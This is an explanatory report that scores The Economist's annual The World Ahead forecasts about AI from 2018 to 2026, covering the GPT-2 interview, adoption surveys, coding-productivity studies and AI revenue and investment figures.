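# The Economist's AI predictions in The World Ahead

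## How The World Ahead makes predictions, and what it said about AI before ChatGPT

The World Ahead is an annual issue of The Economist, the British weekly newspaper, about the coming year. It comes out each November, so The World Ahead 2023 appeared in November 2022. The first edition was published in 1986, and the 2026 edition was the fortieth (The Economist, 2025). Burrell (2020) reports in *Eight lessons for journalists and publishers on predicting the future* that when the idea came up at an editorial meeting, someone complained that the paper wrote about what had happened, not what was going to happen. By 2020 the annual had a circulation of about 1 million.

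Before the 2022 edition, The World Ahead was called The World in..., followed by the year. Tom Standage, who became editor with the 2021 edition, announced the new name in his letter for 2022, *Ten trends to watch in the coming year*. The launch notice, *2022 will be the year of adjusting to new realities*, explained that the new title was more accurate for a guide to the coming year. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular theme of the editor's letter only after OpenAI, an American AI company, released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

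### What is in an edition

The Economist's *The World Ahead 2023* has a fairly typical structure for the series. It opens with an editor's letter listing ten trends, followed by six leaders, in which The Economist gives its own opinion. Most of the rest consists of short articles by correspondents, arranged by region and then by subject (business, finance, science and technology, culture). The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research arm of the same group, supplies ten business trends and forecasts for 15 industries. Outsiders write guest essays, and for 2023 The Economist (2022) announced contributions from Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, and the musician Brian Eno, among others. Another page gives probabilities from the "superforecasters", a group organised by the firm Good Judgment whose members have a measured record of accurate forecasts.

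It matters which of these parts a prediction comes from, because guests give their own opinions and the EIU often repeats another research firm's estimates. The parts also differ in how far readers can check the predictions afterwards.

Flat statements are the easiest predictions to judge. In his letter for 2022, Standage wrote that NASA would crash a space probe into an asteroid, and it did. Questions, which are common in the annual, commit nobody to anything. The annual's writers also like to tell readers to "expect" debate or controversy, which is almost as noncommittal. The Economist's *What next?* (2021), a list of 22 emerging technologies in the 2022 edition, has an example. Its entry on a Harvard plan to release a little dust in the stratosphere, as a test of dimming sunlight, ends with "Whether the test goes ahead or not, expect controversy." No likely course of events could have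 proved that wrong. Much of the same list reports what companies hoped to do in 2022, and those reports stay true even if the companies didn't do it.

The superforecasters assign a probability to each possible outcome. The Economist's *The World Ahead 2022* contrasted this with journalists' hunches and "broad-brush predictions". The superforecasters' forecasts for 2022 were dated 22 October 2021, so a reader can tell what they could have known at the time.

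### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

Standage sometimes gives a probability too. In *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2024*, he gave Donald Trump "a one-in-three chance of regaining the presidency". Trump won in November 2024, so o is 1 and the score is (1/3 − 1)² = 4/9, or about 0.44. A forecast of even odds would have scored better, at (1/2 − 1)² = 0.25. If Trump had lost, Standage would have scored (1/3)², or about 0.11, and beaten the even forecast.

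One in three may still have been a good estimate. If the true chance was one in three, a forecaster who gives that estimate will score 0.44 a third of the time and 0.11 the rest of the time. That averages 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 of someone who always says "even odds". It takes a long run of forecasts to tell whether a forecaster is poor or just unlucky.

Most of the annual's predictions include no number, so this report judges them in words. A forecast *held up* if what it named happened in the period it named. It *partly held up* if a substantial part came true and the rest came late or not at all. It *failed* if the period passed without the event, or if the opposite happened. For example, the 2022 edition's article on inflation ran under the line "It's back—but not for long", but a year later Standage conceded that inflation would stay higher for much longer. A forecast is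 *too vague to score* if almost any outcome would fit it, and *not yet due* if its period is still running. A question gets no verdict, even if its wording strongly suggests an answer.

These verdicts do not cover omissions. Standage told the interviewer Chris Sutcliffe that the annual tries to point out the things "important and worth watching out for next year". Such a guide can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is correct, as Standage accepts. In *How The Economist's predictions for 2022 stacked up*, he named two big misses. The first was an omission, because the writers had foreseen a growing conflict between autocracies and democracies but no shooting war in Europe. They had similarly missed the pandemic two years before. Standage also listed a string of hits, mostly elections, but did not say how many forecasts the edition had made in all, so readers cannot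 calculate a success rate from the article. None of the hits or misses he listed concerned AI. The Economist has continued to review its own forecasts in this way, most recently those for 2025.

### Early forecasts, and an interview with a language model

The annual covered AI well before ChatGPT. Shivakumar, in *The World in 2018*, a digest of that edition for the website Founding Fuel, reports the view that AI and the internet of things (everyday objects with a network connection) were remaking economies much as electricity and the railways once had. The comparison has aged well, but it is too vague to score as a forecast for 2018 because it describes a change already under way and gives no amount or date. The same edition also contained a more definite prediction that politicians would turn on the big technology companies, because of the companies' power rather than AI in particular.

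Two years later, for The World in 2020, Standage, who was not yet the annual's editor, put questions about the big themes of the coming year to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model and a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text to produce words that might plausibly follow the words it was given. When Standage asked which technologies to watch, GPT-2's answer put AI first and described it as "becoming exponentially more powerful".

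*The World in 2020, as forecast by The Economist*, an April 2020 review by a writer at the American think-tank Brookings, picked out three predictions from the interview: turbulence in the world economy, major changes in China, and defeat for Trump in the presidential election. The reviewer had searched about 150 pages of the issue for a warning of the pandemic and found the word "epidemic" once, in an essay on plant genetics. On that basis, the reviewer declared GPT-2 already ahead of The Economist's experts, though probably wrong about Trump. Trump lost the election, as GPT-2 had predicted. The other two predictions are too vague to score; for example, some part of the world economy is turbulent in almost every year.

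GPT-2 deserves very little credit for its election prediction because of how the interview was produced. Standage explained the method in a separate post, which Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really “Interview” an AI?* (2020) quotes at length. Feeding in a bare question did not yield very relevant answers. Standage collected five responses to each question and printed the one that was "most coherent, interesting or amusing". He could not have chosen by accuracy, as nobody yet knew the result. But editors tend to find an answer coherent when it resembles what informed people already expect, and the human forecasters in the same issue also expected Trump to lose. GPT-2's correct prediction therefore adds almost nothing to theirs. Standage himself wrote that GPT-2 was no better at prediction than a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random.

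Critics objected to how the interview was presented. Its introduction described the answers as "unedited". Brendan Dixon, a software architect writing for Mind Matters, a site whose publisher holds that human minds are exceptional, called this dishonest. Standage replied that he had not changed the text of any answer he printed. That is true, but few readers would take "unedited" to mean that each answer was the best of five. The article did link to the account of the method, but only at the very bottom.

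Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, made the same objection in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). He pointed out that for every printed answer there were four less coherent or less funny ones that readers never saw, so the coherence came from the journalist. In his own tests, GPT-2 gave a total of five when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 when asked to continue a passage about four plates with one cookie on each. It got about a fifth of the items right on a small benchmark he had devised. Marcus concluded that predicting the next word does not amount to understanding, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

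Marcus was right about the interview, but the essay was a worse guide to where AI was heading than the offhand answer about AI's growing power that it quoted at the top. OpenAI went on building larger models on the same principle, and that work led to ChatGPT less than three years later. GPT-2's answer repeated something people often write on the internet and did not come from foresight.

In December 2020 Standage told Burrell that GPT-3, the next version, was "even more convincing". He was relaxed about jobs. He said people had wrongly feared since the Industrial Revolution that machines would take them all, and that forecasts of losses had shrunk until the consensus was that automation would create more jobs than it destroyed. Standage, the annual's editor, gave this view in an interview shortly before AI's effect on work became an urgent subject, and did not print it as a forecast in the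 annual.

### The editions for 2022 and 2023

None of Standage's ten trends for 2022 was about AI. Several concerned other areas of technology, including tighter rules for cryptocurrencies, tourists in space, and a "techlash" in which China had overtaken America and Europe in cracking down on its own internet companies. The Economist's special section on 22 emerging technologies had no entry on AI either. Its entries ranged from heat pumps to brain implants and included the metaverse, quantum computing and "virtual influencers", computer-generated characters who advertise products on social media. The section mentioned machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, in passing as part of apps that tell people what to eat. The Economist's thematic index to the edition has headlines on semiconductors, ransomware and the rivalry among antitrust regulators, but none on AI.

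The Economist put the next edition's letter and accompanying articles online on 15 November 2022 and the printed copies on newsstands from 29 November, one day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Standage's letter, which had the same title as the year before, again named ten trends, none of them AI. The technology theme was a "metaverse reality check", in which Standage asked whether working and playing in virtual worlds would catch on beyond video games. The question was sceptical and can't be scored as right or wrong, so it would be unfair to say that the annual predicted the metaverse would succeed. The one firm prediction was that Apple would launch its first headset in 2023. This was partly right, as Apple unveiled the device that June but did not sell it until February 2024. Standage also recommended passkeys, a replacement for passwords, as something more immediately useful.

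AI was also missing from the vocabulary list and the science and technology headlines. *Passkeys?* (Adams, Braun and colleagues, 2022) listed 23 terms that readers would need in 2023, including "vertiport", "dead pool" and "post-quantum cryptography", but not "large language model" or "generative AI", the name for systems that produce text, images or code on request. The six headlines in the science and technology section were about psychedelic medicines, vaccines, spacecraft, the metaverse, sexual well-being and air taxis.

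The edition did include some AI forecasts, however. The EIU's pages, *Ten business trends for 2023, and forecasts for 15 industries*, predicted that the AI market would grow to $500bn. The list of ten trends states this without a source, while the longer text on technology attributes it to IDC, a market-research firm. As printed, the forecast is too vague to score, even though it looks like the most checkable AI forecast of the period. The EIU did not say what counts as the AI market, and the total changes greatly depending on whether it includes only software sold as AI or also the computers and consulting that go with it. The EIU also expected automation to accelerate as businesses tried to offset high wages, and robotaxis to take to the roads in China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. It gave no number of vehicles, so a modest trial would have been enough to make the robotaxi forecast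 true. The edition also included a guest article by the president of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, and an obituary for the supermarket cashier.

The 2023 edition covered AI as a growing market and a way of saving labour. Its letter, vocabulary list and headlines left out the kind of AI that was about to reach the public, and the editor gave the space to virtual worlds and passkeys. The Economist already knew about this kind of AI. Five months earlier, in June 2022, the weekly had run a leader, *Artificial intelligence turns creative*, on "foundation models", the large general-purpose systems that include GPT-3. The leader called them a breakthrough and said they promised a revolution in "high-status brainwork", which the Industrial Revolution had left alone. It added that there were no guarantees, since AI had stumbled before.

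## The 2024 and 2025 editions: spreading use, then a demand for returns

When The World Ahead 2024 came out in November 2023, ChatGPT was almost a year old and AI was one of the ten trends in the editor's letter. Much of what Standage wrote about it described the present. Businesses were adopting AI, regulators were regulating it, and people worried about jobs and election meddling. He also predicted that debate over how to regulate AI would intensify, that "unexpected uses and abuses" would keep appearing, and that the biggest actual impact would be faster coding. The second prediction is too vague to score, since some unexpected uses or abuses would appear in almost any year.

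### Adoption, regulation and elections in 2024

Standage was more specific about adoption when he presented the edition at IESE, a business school in Madrid. According to IESE Insight's *10 world trends from The Economist's Tom Standage*, he said companies had spent 2023 testing generative AI and would probably deploy it widely in 2024, with some successes and some failures, perhaps spectacular ones.

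Standage's forecast partly held up, depending on what counts as deployment. Many organisations used AI somewhere, but few had built it into what they sold. *AI at work but not at scale* reports a 2025 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, in which 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI, up from 78% in 2024. But only 7% of respondents in 2025 said their organisation had fully scaled it. The Economist's edition for 2025 reported that only 5% of American businesses were using AI in their products and services.

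The prediction about regulation held up, but it was a safe one because the European Union was already negotiating its AI Act. At the end of 2023, GZERO Media expected the act to become law the following spring. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its requirements starting later. In America the main fight was over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for certain catastrophic harms. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

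SB 1047 also bears on another part of Standage's prediction, that people would argue over whether talk of "existential risk" (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) is a decoy that benefits incumbents. Those who call it a decoy argue that big companies can afford to comply with strict safety rules and newcomers can't, and that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In his letter, Standage predicted only that people would have this argument, and they did. In Madrid he came closer to taking a side, saying it was time to move on from "killer robots" to unreliability, discrimination and bias. However, OpenAI and Meta, two of the largest developers, opposed SB 1047, while some of the scientists most worried about extinction supported it. Companies that expected such rules to protect them would have had little reason to fight the bill, so this counts against at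 least the simple version of the decoy claim.

The letter mentioned a worry about elections but made no forecast. There were some abuses of AI. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI. Given these findings, Standage's contrast between what people worried about and AI's "actual impact" looks sensible.

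### Smaller models, and Hollywood

Two articles in The Economist's *The World Ahead 2024* had bolder headlines than anything in the letter. One was "AI models will become smaller and faster". Digital Watch's *Focus shifts to improving AI models in 2024*, a summary on a digital-policy website, gives the reasoning. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had taken more than 16,000 specialised chips and cost over $100m. For a widely used model, answering users had come to cost even more than training. A smaller model needs fewer calculations per word, so each answer costs less.

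This forecast held up for models of a given ability. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracks the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The smallest had 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, about 142 times fewer. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

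The largest models did not shrink, though. Meta's biggest open model grew from 70 billion parameters in 2023 to 405 billion in 2024. One of the year's main advances also made models slower. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Fortune (2025) describes it as the first model to do this robustly. Digital Watch's summary lists three ways of getting more out of a model (writing better prompts, training it further on specialised data, and connecting it to other software such as a database), but does not include training it to reason at length. The headline forecast was not unusual. Microsoft, which was developing small models itself, put them on its own list for the year, as The Decoder's *Microsoft predicts three key AI trends for 2024* shows.

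The other headline was "AI will transform every aspect of Hollywood storytelling", with a subheading that predicted more friction too. According to Digital Watch's *The transformative power of AI in the entertainment industry*, the article named three things to watch in 2024. Stories would become more personal and interactive, AI would take over laborious work such as dubbing and special effects, and artists would sue over the use of their work in training. The article's opening example was *Here*, a film that used AI to make Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look younger.

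The headline failed as a forecast for 2024. *Here*, which showed actors with younger faces, came out that November, but one such film did not transform storytelling. GZERO Media reported that the film-maker Tyler Perry put an $800m studio expansion on hold after seeing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but he was reacting to what a tool not yet on sale might do. TheWrap's *8 AI Predictions for 2025* still described a Hollywood blockbuster made with AI as a future event. The line about friction proved accurate. Record companies sued two makers of AI music generators in June 2024, and the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, later noted OpenAI's payments for content and a $1.5bn settlement between Anthropic and authors.

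### Faster coding

Standage's two words on coding, from November 2023, were the best AI forecast in the edition. They were less obvious then than they seem now. Semafor, looking back on predictions for 2025, admitted that people, itself included, had not been talking in 2024 about coding as the first big use of AI. Venture capitalists had expected insurance, health care and manufacturing to lead.

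The evidence from the first tools was positive but mixed. In controlled experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. MIT Sloan describes a trial at three technology companies in which a coding assistant raised productivity, with larger gains for less experienced developers. But in Mind Matters' *AI Adoption is Slowing Amidst the "Biggest Gamble in Business History"* (2024), Jeffrey Funk, a critic of the AI boom, dismissed claims about AI writing code, such as Google's claim that AI wrote a quarter of its code, as mostly describing autocomplete. In a randomised trial published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. The forecast of faster coding therefore held up for 2024, but no common measure could show that this was AI's *biggest* impact.

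The effect became much larger once companies adopted agents, which carry out a programming task over many steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was pull requests, packages of proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before adding them. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

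Some of that rise could have come from other changes at the company. To separate out the part due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person first used an AI tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. On the logarithmic scale of their model, the first jump is 0.11 and the later growth, up to April 2026, is 0.27. Together they give

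e^(0.11 + 0.27) = e^0.38 ≈ 1.46

or 46% more pull requests, which is their main estimate.

That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending, so they treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

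The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise. But humans reviewed only 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and increasingly approved changes without comment. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same pressure on reviewers across many organisations, and its survey found that developers who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up.

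More pull requests need not mean more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains from first draft to finished product with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Their estimates, which add up the effects of successive generations of tools, shrink at each stage:

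| What they counted | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace this human effort at each stage, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means not very easily. A simplified one-stage version of such a model shows why that matters. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into finishing it, both starting at 1 and equally important:

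output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If C rises to 2.8, the equivalent of 180% more code, and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. These percentages are only an illustration, because real production has several stages and AI can help with the later ones too.

In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. The evidence does support Standage's prediction, which was about faster coding rather than more useful software.

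### The "crunch year" forecast

The 2025 edition shifted its focus from what AI did to whether it paid. In *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2025*, Standage (2024) titled the AI item "Crunch time for AI". He called the technology "the biggest gamble in business history", with more than $1trn going into data centres while companies were still unsure how to use it. He asked whether investors would lose their nerve, or whether AI would prove its worth as agents became more capable and AI-developed drugs emerged.

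The edition's main AI article also framed its theme as a question: "Will the bubble burst for AI in 2025, or will it start to deliver?" Neither question gets a verdict. But the article also contained a judgement, which the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger quotes: the gap between investors' enthusiasm and business reality "looks untenable", so 2025 was "shaping up to be a crunch year". The article was slightly more cautious than the letter, saying only that AI "may be" the biggest gamble.

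The case for a crunch began with the low rate of adoption by companies, the 5% already mentioned. Adoption was much higher among workers. As Funk quotes the article, a third of American employees used AI for work once a week, and the share of software engineers using it at least weekly had risen from 40% in 2023 to 78%. Workers did not tell their bosses about much of this use. The article also pointed to OpenAI's revenue, 75% of which came from consumers rather than corporate subscriptions.

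Secret use supports both sides of the argument. It means that company surveys understate how useful people find AI, but also that employers may see little of the benefit, since a worker who finishes early without saying so doesn't raise the firm's profits. Companies needed time to invest, rethink their processes and retrain staff, according to the article, but investors might not wait that long.

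The Digital Speaker's *AI's 2025 Reckoning*, a commentator's summary of the article, lists the technical considerations. Agents capable of complex planning and drugs developed with AI might show the technology's value, but developers were running short of training data, and Chinese engineers were doing well despite limited resources.

### What happened in 2025

The remark about Chinese engineers soon looked perceptive. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1. Fortune attributes the stir it caused more to DeepSeek's openness than to R1's technical innovations. The company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and many details of the training. R1 also suggested a way around the shortage of data, because much of its ability came from training on problems with checkable answers rather than on more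 text.

Investors feared that if good models could be made cheaply, developers might need fewer of the expensive chips that Nvidia sells. Nvidia lost nearly $600bn in market value in one day, according to AllMind AI's *The 2025 tech predictions that came true, and ones that surprised us*. This was the closest 2025 came to the loss of nerve Standage had asked about, but it did not last. In October Nvidia became the first company worth $5trn.

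Spending also rose. Late in 2024 Funk wrote that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google were set to spend more than $300bn on data centres and their equipment in 2025. By the end of 2025 The Economist put spending by large American technology companies at over $400bn, against AI revenues of about $50bn a year. There were signs of unease. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the number of venture-capital deals with AI companies fell by 22% in the third quarter, although the money invested stayed above $45bn for the fourth quarter in a row. Semafor called circular funding, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another's purchases, the biggest story of the second half of the year.

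Investors remained confident in AI, but companies' use of it did little to justify that confidence. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*, published in November 2025, estimated from official surveys of firms that 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, were using AI at work, a percentage point lower than shortly before. This figure is not comparable with the 5% of a year earlier, because the earlier figure counted businesses and the later one gives more weight to large employers. The article also cited a survey of people instead of firms by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues, which found that the share using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. In another survey it cited, daily use at work rose only from 12.1% of working-age adults to 12.6% in a year.

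Surveys of individuals can pick up AI use that employers don't know about. Hartley's figure is well above the one from firms, which fits the article's point about secret use. But neither survey of individuals showed rapid growth, so hidden use is unlikely to have concealed a boom. McKinsey's figures did rise, to 88% of organisations, but they count any use at all.

Agents became more capable, as Standage had assumed in his question, most visibly in programming. Elsewhere, companies lowered their expectations of agents but did not give up on them. Fortune reported in October 2025 that corporate customers were no longer rushing to give every employee a general-purpose agent and were first checking the quality of their own data. No drug discovered with AI won approval that year.

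The "crunch year" forecast therefore failed, if a crunch means that the gap between spending and returns had to close, through either lower spending or higher returns. Investors kept paying, most companies kept experimenting, and the gap that had looked untenable in November 2024 was still there a year later. The Digital Speaker, who answered the article's question when it came out, was more accurate. He expected AI to be everywhere in 2025 without bringing the returns investors wanted, which he thought would come in 2026 or 2027.

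## The 2026 edition: boom, bust or backlash

The Economist published *The World Ahead 2026* in November 2025, when AI companies were still spending far more than they earned. Its contents include a leader with the line "AI's true impact will become apparent in the coming year", followed by the question of whether it would be boom, bust or backlash. According to The Week's *Why 2025 was a pivotal year for AI*, these stood for economic revival, financial bust and social backlash, and The Economist thought all three possible.

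The Economist put AI revenue at about $50bn a year, a sum it called "measly", as quoted in The Week. That is an eighth of what Apple or Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in. Large American technology companies spent about eight times AI's annual revenue on data centres in 2025. A data centre can earn money for several years, so revenue did not have to match spending at once. But revenue also has to cover electricity and staff, and one estimate in the leader, repeated by Wladawsky-Berger, was that spending would reach $7trn by the end of the decade.

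AI was seventh among the ten trends in the editor's letter, *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2026* (Standage, 2025). Standage wrote that spending on AI infrastructure "may also be concealing economic weakness in America", and asked whether the bubble would burst. He added that a crash would not mean the technology lacked real value, any more than earlier crashes had for railways, electricity or the internet. The passage's only firm forecast for 2026 is that concern about AI's effect on jobs, particularly those of graduates, would deepen "either way".

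Good Judgment's *What the "superforecasters" predict for major events in 2026* covers a transfer of fuel between two Starship spacecraft in orbit, America's midterm elections and tariffs, the war in Ukraine and the Nobel Peace Prize. It does not cover AI, so it does not make the rest of the edition's AI predictions more precise.

### How each outcome would come about

A boom depended on companies adopting AI. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, The Economist called "the rate of formal adoption", along with the success of adoption efforts, a key indicator for 2026. Formal adoption means that a company itself builds AI into its work, which excludes employees' secret use. If adoption picked up, investors would keep believing that their patience would pay off. Adoption was still low in September 2025, when 9.9% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services, according to a US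 Census Bureau figure cited in Santander's *The macroeconomic effects of artificial intelligence*.

Wladawsky-Berger notes that electric power arrived in the early 1880s, but productivity growth did not speed up until about 40 years later, after manufacturers had reorganised their factories and developed the assembly line. Even if AI spreads several times faster than electricity did, real benefits might not show up in the productivity figures for 2026.

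The Economist argued that a bust would start with disappointing adoption, because any sign of slow or absent gains could cause valuations to fall. The damage would then spread beyond investors, as companies built fewer data centres and households that owned shares felt poorer and spent less. Trillions of dollars of American household wealth were at stake. Data centres and rising share prices had helped to mask the effects of tariffs, lower migration and uncertainty, so the economy would lose that support while it still needed it.

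Other forecasters thought a crash could come even if AI did well. The Council of the European Union's *Prospects for 2026* (2026), a digest of 35 outlooks including Standage's letter, summarises a warning by the investor Ruchir Sharma in the *Financial Times*. Sharma worried that money could become scarce because of higher short-term interest rates, a loss of faith in America's central bank or smaller flows of foreign capital. Most forecasters in the digest did not expect the bubble to burst yet.

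In his letter, Standage links a backlash to fear for jobs, and the Council's digest adds the environmental impact of data centres. Either concern could affect the economy if voters or local authorities blocked construction, or if workers resisted the tools their employers had bought.

### Could the forecast have failed?

More than one of the three outcomes can happen. A boom can cause a backlash, because the more work AI can do, the more workers have to fear from it. A boom can also end in a bust. Rajan (2026), a finance professor at the University of Chicago, worries about workers losing their jobs to AI while companies struggle to service huge debts, which would combine a backlash with a financial crisis. The best he hopes for is a rollout slow enough for workers to learn to use AI in their jobs, in an industry with enough competition to spread the benefits.

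Boom, bust and backlash could occur in any combination, and only a year with none of them would have counted against The Economist. Even then, it could have replied that AI's true impact had turned out to be small. The line about AI's true impact is therefore too vague to score, and this report gives no verdict on the question that follows it. The previous edition's "crunch year" forecast was riskier.

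Like The Economist, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, expected 2026 to be decisive. He wrote that the debate between breathless predictions and cautious scepticism would end that year. Both forecasts would have been easier to judge with definitions and numbers. The Economist could, for example, have defined a bust as a 30% fall in a particular share index and given its probability, then done the same for the other two outcomes. The three probabilities need not have added up to 100%, because the outcomes can coincide.

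### A boom in revenue, but not yet in productivity

AI companies' revenue rose far beyond what the leader's figure would have led readers to expect. Around the end of 2025, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $20bn. The most dramatic growth in 2026 was at its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, covers the company's figures for July to September. In those three months a single company took in a third of what The Economist had estimated for all AI revenue in a year. The increase on the same quarter of 2025 was 1,127%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). That implies revenue a year earlier of

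$16.8bn ÷ (1 + 11.27) ≈ $1.4bn

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81bn by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This figure scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so it describes the current pace, not money already earned. Anthropic also warned in the fine print of its filing that growth might slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

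Fast revenue growth does not prove that many more companies have adopted AI. A software team that switches from autocomplete to agents running for hours will pay much more, even though its employer already counted as an adopter. The growth is better evidence that companies' AI efforts are succeeding, which is the second half of The Economist's indicator. Customers probably would not increase their spending this quickly if they were getting nothing for it, though some may be experimenting on generous budgets.

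Capital spending also continued. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) estimated in July that the boom would have put more than $1trn into AI infrastructure by the end of the year. They criticise the industry's grander claims but still expect AI to have an effect on the scale of the internet.

The economic revival is much harder to find. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a newsletter from Faster, Please!, links to a July 2026 *New York Times* article headlined "Workers Are More Productive Than Ever. A.I. Isn't the Key". The investment-research firm Morningstar likewise judged, in *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, that AI's boost to productivity growth had probably not yet accelerated. Part of the explanation is the size of America's economy, which produces more than $30trn a year. Even Anthropic's $81bn run rate is only about a quarter of 1% of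 that, and some of the money comes from abroad. Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, but the gain would have to be many times what they pay to stand out in national statistics.

Sources also disagree about Standage's suggestion that AI spending was hiding weakness in the American economy. The Daily Star's *Gain and pain will battle for leading role in 2026* supports him, saying that America escaped a downturn in 2025 because of heavy spending on data centres and the confidence that came with rising shares. However, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI's contribution to American growth that year at "basically zero", according to *The Great AI Paradox* (2026).

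The way economists calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of a country, helps to explain how hundreds of billions of dollars could add so little:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is household spending, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Suppose a company spends $100m on a data centre, including $70m on imported chips. Investment rises by $100m and imports by $70m, so GDP rises by only $30m. AI investment can therefore hide less economic weakness when America imports more of the equipment. This calculation leaves out the effect of rising share prices on household spending, which could still have hidden some weakness. Standage was describing the present and wrote only "may", so his remark gets no verdict.

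### No bust, but larger bets

AI did not cause a general crash in 2026. 24/7 Wall St. put the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, above 7,600 in November, compared with roughly 6,800 when the edition came out. Investors also kept funding AI companies. New Left Review, a left-wing journal sceptical of the boom, reports that Anthropic raised $95bn and OpenAI $122bn that year.

The Economist's leader described a bust in which AI delivered too little. Some shares plunged early in the year, but for almost the opposite reason. Vox reported that traders were selling software companies because they had decided AI would soon make many of them obsolete. A few months earlier, commentators had mostly been warning that AI was a bubble.

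The case for an eventual crash rests on how much revenue the industry still needs. Transformer reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $830bn, about 40 times its annualised revenue. It also cited the consultancy Bain's estimate that AI companies would need $2trn in combined annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing they were expected to use. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026 was about 4% of that.

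Anthropic's own commitments are a good illustration. EconoTimes reports that the company had agreed to $900.9bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expected $451.6bn of this to fall due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over the roughly four years and two months that remained, that is

$451.6bn ÷ 4.17 ≈ $108bn a year

This is more than the company's run rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for its computers. But New Left Review was out of date when it described both companies as running "massive losses". Anthropic told investors that it was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs. 24/7 Wall St. puts its operating loss for that quarter at $567m, only about 3% of revenue.

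OpenAI may be more exposed. Early in the year, the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit* argued that the danger was "an OpenAI bubble specifically" and not a broad one. It asked whether American capital markets could keep financing such heavy investment before the revenue arrived. Anthropic's growth makes a bubble confined to OpenAI more plausible, because one company can now succeed while another fails. But the two buy from many of the same suppliers, so the failure of either would probably hurt others besides its shareholders.

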